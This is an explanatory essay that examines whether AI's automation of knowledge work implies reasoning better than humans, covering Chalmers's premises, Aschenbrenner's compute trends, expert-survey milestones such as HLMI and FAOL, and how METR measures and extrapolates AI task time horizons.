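# Does Automating Knowledge Work Lead to AI That Reasons Better Than Humans? How to Judge the Forecast and Its Evidence

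## What the claim says and what it depends on

Many researchers and forecasters expect that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will take over more and more knowledge work and go on to reason better than people in general. The statistician I. J. Good published a version of this idea in the 1960s, the philosopher David Chalmers broke it into premises in 2010, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, added trend lines and dates in 2024. The forecast makes one claim about work and another about reasoning, and the link between them needs its own argument.

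### Knowledge work, tasks and jobs

Knowledge work is paid work that people do mainly by thinking and at a computer, and that produces information, decisions or designs. Accounting and programming clearly qualify, but other jobs are harder to classify. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions* (2026), defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, argued about which jobs those were. Plumbing, for example, requires a lot of knowledge but also physical work. Psychiatry involves no physical work, but one reader doubted that a machine could replace a psychiatrist even if it said all the same things.

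A job is a bundle of tasks. A machine automates a task when it produces the result without a person doing the work, but it automates the job only when it does everything in the bundle, including identifying which task comes next. The difference matters a lot for output. *From AGI to Superintelligence* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes the standard economic point that when 70% of something is automated, the other 30% soon limits the speed of the whole. If a machine instantly does seven hours of a ten-hour job, the worker still has three hours of work left, so the worker can get through at most about 3.3 times as much.

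AI may also be able to do a job without being used to do it. Alexander uses the term "diffusion gap" for the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI doing half of them. During that time, firms have to buy the systems, deal with regulators and fit the software to their own files. In two anecdotes from the same period, one of his readers, a technical lead, reported that senior engineers at his company no longer write code by hand, while another, at a state agency, reported that nothing had changed in 18 months.

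Reasoning here means working out what is true or what to do from the available information, on problems new to the reasoner. Examples include proving a theorem and deciding that a project isn't worth finishing. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, which lets him set aside whether a machine has a conscious mind, and reasoning can be measured the same way. "In general" means that the advantage holds across most kinds of problem, so a program that is better only at chess doesn't qualify. A formal milestone would need to specify how many kinds, and which people the AI must outperform.

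### Automation without reasoning

Machines have automated knowledge work for decades without reasoning at all. As one Astral Codex Ten reader pointed out, calculation and data processing were once a large part of knowledge work, and computers took them over so completely that people no longer think of them as work.

Firms can also automate a job by splitting it into routine parts. Suppose an insurer divides claims handling into reading a form, looking up the policy limit and comparing two numbers, and sends unusual claims to a person. The software might close nine claims in ten. Measured by the number of claims, the work would be 90% automated, though no step would have required more than a lookup.

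So the percentage of work automated is weak evidence by itself. The objection is weaker, though, for work that nobody has reduced to steps. A spreadsheet follows a procedure its user specifies, but a modern AI system asked to find out why a program crashes has to find the procedure itself. The evidence therefore depends on which tasks machines take over, and a rising share is stronger evidence as the remaining tasks become harder to write rules for. The same reader went further and called every threshold short of 100% meaningless, because people move to the parts that matter more. That is a reasonable point about employment, but it doesn't settle anything about reasoning, where the content of the last 10% matters more than its size.

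### What current systems are

The current forecasts are based on language models. A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, that developers first train to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. They then use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores can come from human raters or from automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests. Models solve much harder mathematics problems when they write out intermediate steps before answering. An agent is a model set up to take many actions in a row, such as running code, towards a goal.

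Researchers track AI progress by scoring systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Aschenbrenner, in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), describes the history of MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems. In 2021 the best models solved about 5% of them, and the benchmark's makers wrote that strong mathematical reasoning would probably need new algorithms. By mid-2022 the best score was 50%, and by 2024 it was above 90%.

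He also cites a result that shows how much performance depends on what developers build around a model. On a set of agent tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the bare GPT-4 model scored 5%. With the same underlying model, the version that OpenAI released scored 20%, and better training, tools and supporting software later raised the score to nearly 40%.

### From Good's machine to Chalmers's premises

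In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966, though later writers usually date the paper to 1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that this machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it were docile enough to tell them how to control it. James Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that most people who quote the passage leave out this condition.

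Good expected his machine by 2000. The bigger problem here is that his argument starts by assuming a machine that already beats everyone at everything, which is the conclusion of the forecast about knowledge work.

Chalmers filled in the earlier steps. He writes AI for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises, each of which holds only if nothing such as a war or a decision to stop gets in the way:

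1. Equivalence: there will be AI.
2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

The argument about knowledge work depends most on the extension premise. Chalmers supports it with the idea of an extendible method, a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to produce greater intelligence. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Brain emulation, a close simulation of a particular brain, is not obviously extendible either, because a more faithful copy of a person is still only as clever as the person. Machine learning looks extendible because people can improve the algorithm and run it for longer to get a better system. Someone who denies this has to hold that humans are at or near a limit of possible intelligence, or that the human ability to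 build intelligence happens to end exactly at the human level. Chalmers finds neither view very plausible but doesn't rule them out.

Language models come from machine learning, but their first stage of training is imitating human text, which is somewhat like emulation. A system that imitated every specialist at once would still have more breadth than any of them. Aschenbrenner uses AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, to illustrate the worry that imitation alone might not take models beyond human ability. AlphaGo first learned from expert human games, then played millions of games against itself, and only the self-play took it past human level. He calls finding an equivalent of self-play for language models a key research problem, and the key to surpassing human intelligence. Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate, but every game of Go has a winner, and much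 knowledge work has no such clear result.

The amplification premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is false, the explosion can stall. In his example, a 10% gain in one generation leads to only 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. The total gain then levels off at about 21% over the starting point.

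Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't assume a single quantity called intelligence, which is the closest to the question about knowledge work. Let G be an ability that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, such as programming. Let H be an ability that people care about, such as a specific kind of reasoning. If G grows because each system helps create a more capable one, H grows with it only if the two are correlated. People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, but machines may not. Chalmers suspects that intelligence would correlate more closely with a capacity for calculation than with a capacity for wisdom. If machines become very good at programming while their judgment about people or strategy improves slowly, AI could automate a lot of knowledge work without becoming the general reasoner in the forecast.

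### Aschenbrenner's trend lines

Chalmers put the odds of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Aschenbrenner thought AI that could do the work of an AI researcher was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He based this on growth in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The computation used to train developers' largest models had grown by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, and algorithmic efficiency had grown at about the same rate, so effective compute was growing about tenfold a year. He expected it to grow about 100,000-fold between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, similar to its growth between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023.

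*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by a mostly Google DeepMind team, estimates nearly the same yearly rate. It multiplies 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more spending and 3 for better algorithms to get 11.25, which it rounds down to 10. Both calculations use some of the same estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The effect of a tenfold increase on a model's abilities is harder to estimate. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, admitted that the comparison was flawed, and projected another jump of that size. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", which means giving models memory, tools and time to think. He compared a 2024 model to a bright new employee five minutes into the first day, who knows nothing about the company. Removing such limits, he argued, would produce a "drop-in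 remote worker", an agent that joins a firm, reads its documents and works independently for weeks to finish a project. He expected such systems to automate nearly every job that people can do remotely. He acknowledged that developers might run out of good training data, that the trend lines might break, and that unhobbling might produce expert chatbots but never expert colleagues.

### Two routes past human level

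Aschenbrenner describes two ways of getting from human-level AI to something well beyond it, and they need different evidence.

On the first, trend continuation, AI keeps improving past human level as it did before. The same inputs keep growing, the same methods keep working, and systems that matched people overtake them a few years later. This growth in capability produces both the automation of knowledge work and the better reasoning, so the automation does not cause the better reasoning.

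On the second route, automated research, AI progress speeds up because AI systems take over one kind of knowledge work, that of AI researchers, who read papers, write code and run experiments on computers. Aschenbrenner stresses that only AI research needs to be automated for this to happen. He imagined the equivalent of 100 million researchers compressing a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and named limited computing power for experiments as the most important obstacle. Genewein and colleagues also treat such a speedup as possible, but note that friction in finite systems usually slows fast growth into an S-shaped curve, and that nobody knows when this would happen in AI research.

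The second route has lately become central to the debate. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, described forecasters shifting to earlier dates after METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. He agreed with the shift but worried that some were overreacting. Much of the discussion treated "research taste", a feel for which ideas are worth testing, as the main thing people still contributed.

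### The order can reverse

The forecast puts office work before superior reasoning, but they needn't happen in that order. Alexander observes that AI can already answer quantum physics problems, which demand more of a person than most knowledge work does, yet still cannot do most knowledge jobs. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AI that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks to be superhuman on many of them from the start. Their examples of current AI work include a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, both from OpenAI's own reports. A person who could do either would have no trouble with an expenses spreadsheet, but the spreadsheet may be harder for an AI system if a colleague knows the rules and hasn't written them down.

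Slow adoption in offices is therefore poor evidence that AI cannot out-reason experts, and a brilliant result in mathematics is poor evidence that it can run an office. Test scores also need caution. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay discussed in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, points out that GPT-4's reported place in the top 10% on the bar exam shows very little about its ability to practise law, because candidates can do well by recalling and applying what they have memorised.

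### Four questions

Whether the forecast deserves belief turns on four questions, and the two routes do not depend on them equally.

1. Do the measured gains continue? Benchmark scores and the length of task that AI completes have to keep rising, which in turn requires growth in computation, data and efficiency. Both routes start here, though automated research could survive a slowdown that came after AI had learned to do the research.
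2. Do the gains hold in real work? Automated research needs a yes only inside AI companies, so disappointing results in law firms or hospitals would count for less against it.
3. Do they extend to judgment, and past the best humans? Developers can reward a model automatically on a checkable task, one with a quick test of success. On a judgment task, such as choosing a research direction, success is hard to define or slow to confirm. A no here would damage both routes, since the result would be very capable systems that still relied on people to decide what was worth doing.
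4. Does automating AI research speed up the rest? Trend continuation does not need it to. If the answer is no, the forecast keeps its ordinary pace and its later dates.

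## Defining "better than humans" so that the forecast can be scored

To answer any of those four questions, a forecaster first has to define "reasons better than humans" by choosing which people AI has to beat, at which tasks, how reliably and how cheaply, and who judges the result. These choices can move a forecast by decades.

### Which people

Chalmers compared machines with the average human and with the most intelligent human. A forecast about knowledge work could also compare them with the median worker in an occupation, a good specialist, the best person in the field, a team, or a specialist who uses AI. An AI system that drafts contracts better than the median lawyer could take over a lot of legal work and still reason worse than the lawyer a client would hire for a difficult case.

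A specialist who uses AI is the hardest standard for AI to beat, and it gets harder as AI improves. Suppose AI diagnoses illnesses better than doctors do, but a doctor who uses AI does better than either one alone. Hospitals would still have a reason to employ doctors, because they catch some of the AI's mistakes. A forecast that AI will reason better than people should therefore compare it with people who work without AI, while a forecast that AI will replace them should compare it with people who use it.

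### Which tasks, how reliably and at what price

Producing a single outstanding result and doing a whole job are very different tests. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Anthropic, found that 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Among Anthropic's staff, the figures were 91% and over half. The low figure for jobs is consistent with the higher one for discoveries because a discovery takes only one success in many attempts, whereas a job requires AI to succeed at nearly everything, week after week.

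A threshold needs to include a success rate. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from a US government list of what each occupation involves. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. The paper projects that, if the trend continues, AI will complete most text-based tasks at "minimally sufficient quality" 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

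That standard tests whether AI can substitute for a professional, and work can be good enough to use without being better than a professional's. Even high success rates on single tasks can mean frequent failures over a day. If a job involves 20 such tasks a day and failures are independent, a system that succeeds 97% of the time would finish about 54% of days without a failure, and one that succeeds 88% of the time would finish about 8% of days without one. People fail too, so a fair threshold would use the workers' own failure rate on the same tasks.

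Price matters when judging whether AI will automate knowledge work, but not when judging whether it reasons better than humans. A system that proved theorems better than any mathematician and cost ten times a mathematician's salary would reason better than mathematicians but replace few of them.

### The milestones in use

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 using two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines, without human help, can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when machines can do the same for every occupation. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that respondents have to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in jury service, and consider what is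 feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Both definitions leave open whether "human workers" means typical workers or the best ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it defines AGI as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

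Metaculus, a public forecasting website, defines general AI by lists of tests. Its "weakly general" AI is a single system that passes a Turing test (a judge can't tell it from a person in conversation), scores 90% on a set of common-sense language puzzles, reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam, and learns to explore an Atari game within 100 hours of play. Its "first general" AI has to pass a longer and more hostile Turing test, answer questions across many academic subjects, solve programming problems and control a robot that assembles a complicated model car. These tests are much easier to score than HLMI, but they measure something different, and a system that reasons brilliantly could fail the second list because its robot drops a part.

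Lists and scenarios are also hard to score when only some of their conditions are met. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a survey of economists, in which FRI took part, that included a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030. In it, AI completes years of research in days, produces prize-winning writing and music, and acts with the independence of a chief executive. The economists gave this a 14% chance on average. If AI managed the research but couldn't run a company, it isn't clear how to score the forecast.

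The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, defines its milestones by what a company would choose. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would keep it over its human software engineers if it had to choose. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, first tied this to the time horizon, the length of task that AI completes at a stated success rate. But nobody knows which length would let a company do without engineers, or whether any finite length would. They now prefer coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes the engineers at AI companies.

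Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift was about 2 in August 2026, that the gain (uplift minus one) doubles every five months, and that the automated coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. With a threshold of 32, the median in the group's full model, it takes 25 months, so the vagueness of the threshold changes the result by only about four months. The choice of starting measurement matters more. An internal Anthropic survey gave an average uplift of 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. At the same doubling time, reaching an uplift of 20 takes 13 months from a starting uplift of 4 and 33 months from 1.2.

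An automated coder doesn't have to reason better than a good engineer, because a company might get more value from thousands of cheap copies working day and night than from a better but smaller human team. Having many copies helps less in reaching the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) milestone, the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Experiments use scarce computing power, and many mediocre researchers would waste it on bad ideas, so the all-AI team would probably have to choose its experiments well.

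The last milestone is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe it both as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and as AI that can automate all white-collar work. These descriptions are similar but not equivalent, because AI could automate an office by matching its staff at a lower price, without outdoing top experts at anything. The group gives TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, and the meaning of that forecast depends on which description is used.

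| Milestone | What AI has to beat | Scope | Does it require better reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Human workers, on quality and price | Every task | Yes, though perhaps only better than typical workers |
| FAOL | Human workers, on quality and price | Every occupation | Yes, with the same doubt |
| FRI's AGI | The 90th-percentile professional | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Yes, better than most experts |
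| Metaculus, weakly general | Fixed pass marks | Four tests | No |
| Metaculus, first general | Fixed pass marks | Four tests, one with a robot | No |
| Automated coder | A company's engineers without AI | Coding | No, substitution is enough |
| SAR | The best human researchers without AI | AI research | Probably, in one field |
| TED-AI | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Yes |

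### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

The 2,778 researchers who answered the 2023 survey, all of whom had published at leading AI venues, gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116. These dates are inconsistent if an occupation consists of tasks. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can then do every occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI.

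The first survey showed the same pattern. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on that survey, put the 50% date for FAOL 122 years away.

| Year of answers | HLMI, 50% date | FAOL, 50% date | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know the cause but suggest several possible ones. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to say when AI would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation likely to be among the last that AI could replace. They may also have pictured physical work when thinking about occupations but not about tasks, or forecast adoption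 despite the instruction not to.

Thinking about particular jobs seems the most plausible of these explanations. "Every task" is abstract, while "surgeon" brings to mind a patient with unusual anatomy and a family who want to talk. Physical work fits the answers less well, because the occupations respondents named as likely to be among the last automated were mostly not manual. The largest groups were computing and mathematics (91 answers) and the sciences (77). The workers in Anthropic's survey, who doubted that AI would do their own jobs, may have been thinking the same way, though the survey didn't test this.

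The dates also depend on how the survey team asked for them and processed the answers. Half the respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For HLMI, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. The team fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The 2116 date for FAOL was 93 years away, well past the latest date the second group was usually asked about, so it depends partly on the shape of the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

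Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, points to another inconsistency in the 2023 answers. Respondents gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after HLMI. He argues that a machine that does everything better than people, with a completely different design, is already vastly better. A respondent could fairly reply that the definition of HLMI requires only "better", by any margin, which is another reason to state the margin.

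The gap persists in the latest edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026. According to the Hungarian outlet Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 50% dates are now 2042 and 2098, and AI Impacts still can't fully explain the difference. Researchers answered the survey in December 2024, 21 months before publication, and only about 10% of those invited replied. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey used to find participants. Even so, the 56 years between the two dates is more than either date has moved from one edition to the next. A commentator can therefore accurately cite AI researchers for whichever date suits the argument.

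### When both sides win

In September 2026, some people took the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the arrival of AGI, and others, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, disputed it. Both sides could point to the same benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, which tests systems on unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored almost 100% with memory-handling features OpenAI designed, but 62.7% in the standard setup that ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses to compare models. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Nobody had agreed beforehand whether supporting software like this was part of the AI, or whether a perfect score on puzzles would count as AGI.

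A written definition isn't enough to score a forecast if its key words are vague. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers and defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, states that 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible. It was a small online poll, so the exact shares mean little. But the researchers were judging the same systems over the same nine days, and "a wide range" and "well-trained" left them room to disagree.

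A forecast that could clearly fail would look more like this:

> By the end of 2030, an AI system and professionals at the 90th percentile of their fields will receive the same assignments, files and deadlines. The professionals will work without AI. In at least 90 of 100 knowledge occupations chosen in advance, senior reviewers who don't know who produced each piece of work will prefer the AI's work more often than not.

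The thresholds are arbitrary, and someone else could reasonably choose 2035 or compare AI with the best person in each field. This forecast deliberately leaves out price. A second forecast, about replacing workers, would include price and let the professionals use AI. The weak point is relying on reviewers, who can recognise better work only if they can follow it. It may also take years to find out whether some work, such as a research plan, was right.

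## Measuring the length of tasks AI completes, and extending the trend

Nobody can score this kind of forecast until its deadline, so forecasters rely on trends in what AI can already do. The best-known trend is METR's time horizon, which expresses an AI system's ability in hours of skilled human work. Horizons have grown so steadily since 2019 that many people extend the trend years ahead, to AI that completes work that would take a skilled person a month or a year. Whether that is justified depends on how METR measures each point and which curve people fit to the points.

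### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a test of success that a program can run. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes a procedure with four steps:

1. Time people on the tasks. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to finish each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, the square root of one times four.
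2. Run AI agents on the same tasks. METR runs each agent six times on each task.
3. Fit a curve. METR uses a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. Read off the horizon. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The equation for the curve is:

> logit(p) = b (log₂ H − log₂ t)

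Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task of length t, H is its 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p). When t equals H, the right side is zero, so the odds are even and p is 50%. Each doubling of t lowers the right side by b.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original suite. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. The two horizons differ by a factor of 10.7, or 3.4 doublings. So b is 1.39 divided by 3.4, or about 0.4, and each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by about two thirds. On this curve, the model has roughly a 40% chance of completing a task of nine and a half hours and a 31% chance of completing one of 19 hours.

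The same curve would put the model's 99% horizon at about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

The choice between a 50% and an 80% success rate can also change how much progress appears between models. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, gave METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Three months later, Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was double GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. The two horizons have grown at similar rates over several years, according to METR, but the gain between two neighbouring models can be large or almost nothing depending on the success rate used.

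### What the number means

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. Length is only a rough guide to difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon won't succeed half the time on every two-hour task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

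Many short tasks do not add up to a long one. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could split the work. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

There are at least two explanations for why AI succeeds less often on longer tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord treats a long task as a chain of short steps, with the same small risk of failure at each. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, suggests that a longer task is more likely to contain one very hard step that decides the result. In his version, the odds of success halve whenever the number of steps doubles.

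If the number of steps is proportional to a task's length, both ideas predict Opus 4.5's 80% horizon from its 50% horizon of 289 minutes. Ord's model implies about 93 minutes and Hilton's about 72, but METR's fitted curve gave 27. So Opus 4.5 failed on short tasks more often than either idea predicts, which fits the GPT-5 result. Some short tasks are hard for AI for reasons that have little to do with how long they take a person.

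### From two seconds to a working week

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025. Its chart now covers models from GPT-2, which could do tasks that take a person about two seconds, to GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
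| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | |

The rows from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 come from the table METR published in January 2026. The figures for GPT-2 and Opus 4.6 come from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The figure for Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information.

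METR measured these models with two versions of its task suite. The original, TH1, had 170 tasks, of which only 14 would take a person eight hours or more. In January 2026 METR replaced it with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks, 31 of them that long. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily pass without doing the work.

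When METR changed the tasks, its estimates for some models shifted a lot, even though the models had not changed. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR also switched the software it used to run the tests, but found that this made little difference.

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that usually keeps a fitted curve from getting too steep. When a model succeeds at most of the tasks, a curve that is too flat overstates the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, which is its time horizon. According to METR's note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's results on a new suite, TH2, in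 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), TH2 has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and METR also tested tasks that depend on judgment, on which models still did worse than people.

### How fast the horizon doubles

The answer depends on the suite and on the first year of the fit. METR's own comparison in January 2026 gave these doubling times for the 50% horizon:

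| Suite | Fitted since 2019 | Fitted since 2023 | Fitted since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 | 196 days | 165 days | 109 days |
| TH1.1 | 196 days | 131 days | 89 days |

For the longest period, METR reused the TH1 estimates for models from before 2023 without testing them again. In the top row, the drop from 196 to 109 days comes entirely from leaving out the years before 2024, since the tasks are the same. The new suite also lowers the figure for the fit since 2023, from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

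Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, for TH2. That is slower than the 89 days METR had already found for models since 2024 on TH1.1, and almost the same as the 109 days on TH1. The speedup from the seven months in METR's first paper came around 2024, and on these figures growth in the horizon hasn't sped up again since, though people often compare the 3.6 months with the seven as if AI progress had become twice as fast in 20 months. The March correction also lowered the recent horizons, which would make the 89-day doubling time somewhat longer.

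METR's original chart, from March 2025, showed the length of tasks AI completes doubling every seven months, not every four as Newsroom America reports. Four months is close to the TH1.1 figure for models since 2023.

AI time horizons grew much faster in 2026 than the seven-month doubling trend predicted. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member calculated that the trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, starting from about five hours for Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview was already at 16 hours or more in the spring, and Astra reached about 40 by the autumn. A doubling time of 3.6 months from the same starting point gives about 50 hours at the end of the year, which fits these results much better.

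### Extending the line to a working year

Suppose Astra's horizon in September 2026 was 40 hours, and a forecaster wants to know when it will reach 2,000 hours, about one year of full-time work. That is a fiftyfold increase, or 5.6 doublings. It would take about 20 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and about 40 months if it doubles every 7 months.

| Doubling time | 2,000 hours at 50% success | 2,000 hours at 80% success |
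|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | May 2028 | mid-2029 |
| 7 months | around the start of 2030 | late 2031 |

The last column assumes that the 80% horizon stays 3.4 doublings behind the 50% horizon, as it was for Opus 4.5. The gap may be narrower for newer models. Naam's essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which criticizes such extrapolations, gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, two doublings below its 50% horizon of 16 hours. With that gap, the fast trend would reach an 80% horizon of 2,000 hours in about 28 months instead of 33.

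Shorter extrapolations are safer because they rely less on the doubling time. A month of work is about 167 hours, roughly two doublings from 40 hours. The fast trend reaches that length in the spring of 2027 and the slow one near the end of that year. When METR first published the seven-month trend, extrapolating it gave a date between 2027 and 2031 for month-long tasks.

Even if the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in 2028, AI may not be able to do a year of an employee's work. The people METR times know little about the project beforehand, like a new hire or a freelancer. Naam notes that someone who knows the field well might finish up to ten times faster. If so, a 2,000-hour task on METR's scale would take an insider about 200 hours, or five weeks. The horizon would have to grow another tenfold to cover a full year of an insider's work, which adds 12 months to the fast forecast and 23 to the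 slow one.

### Which curve to extend

All these dates assume an exponential curve, meaning each doubling takes as long as the one before. In its first paper, METR compared three curves using models released up to March 2025. A straight line, on which the horizon gains the same number of hours each year, fitted much worse than the exponential. So did a hyperbola, which rises faster and faster until it reaches infinity on a particular date.

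Growth can be faster than exponential without following that hyperbola. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then goes from 40 to 2,000 hours in about 16 months, instead of the 20 it would take if the doubling time stayed constant. It becomes infinite after 36 months, because infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. The choice between the two curves therefore makes little difference to a forecast for 2028 but a very large difference to one for 2030.

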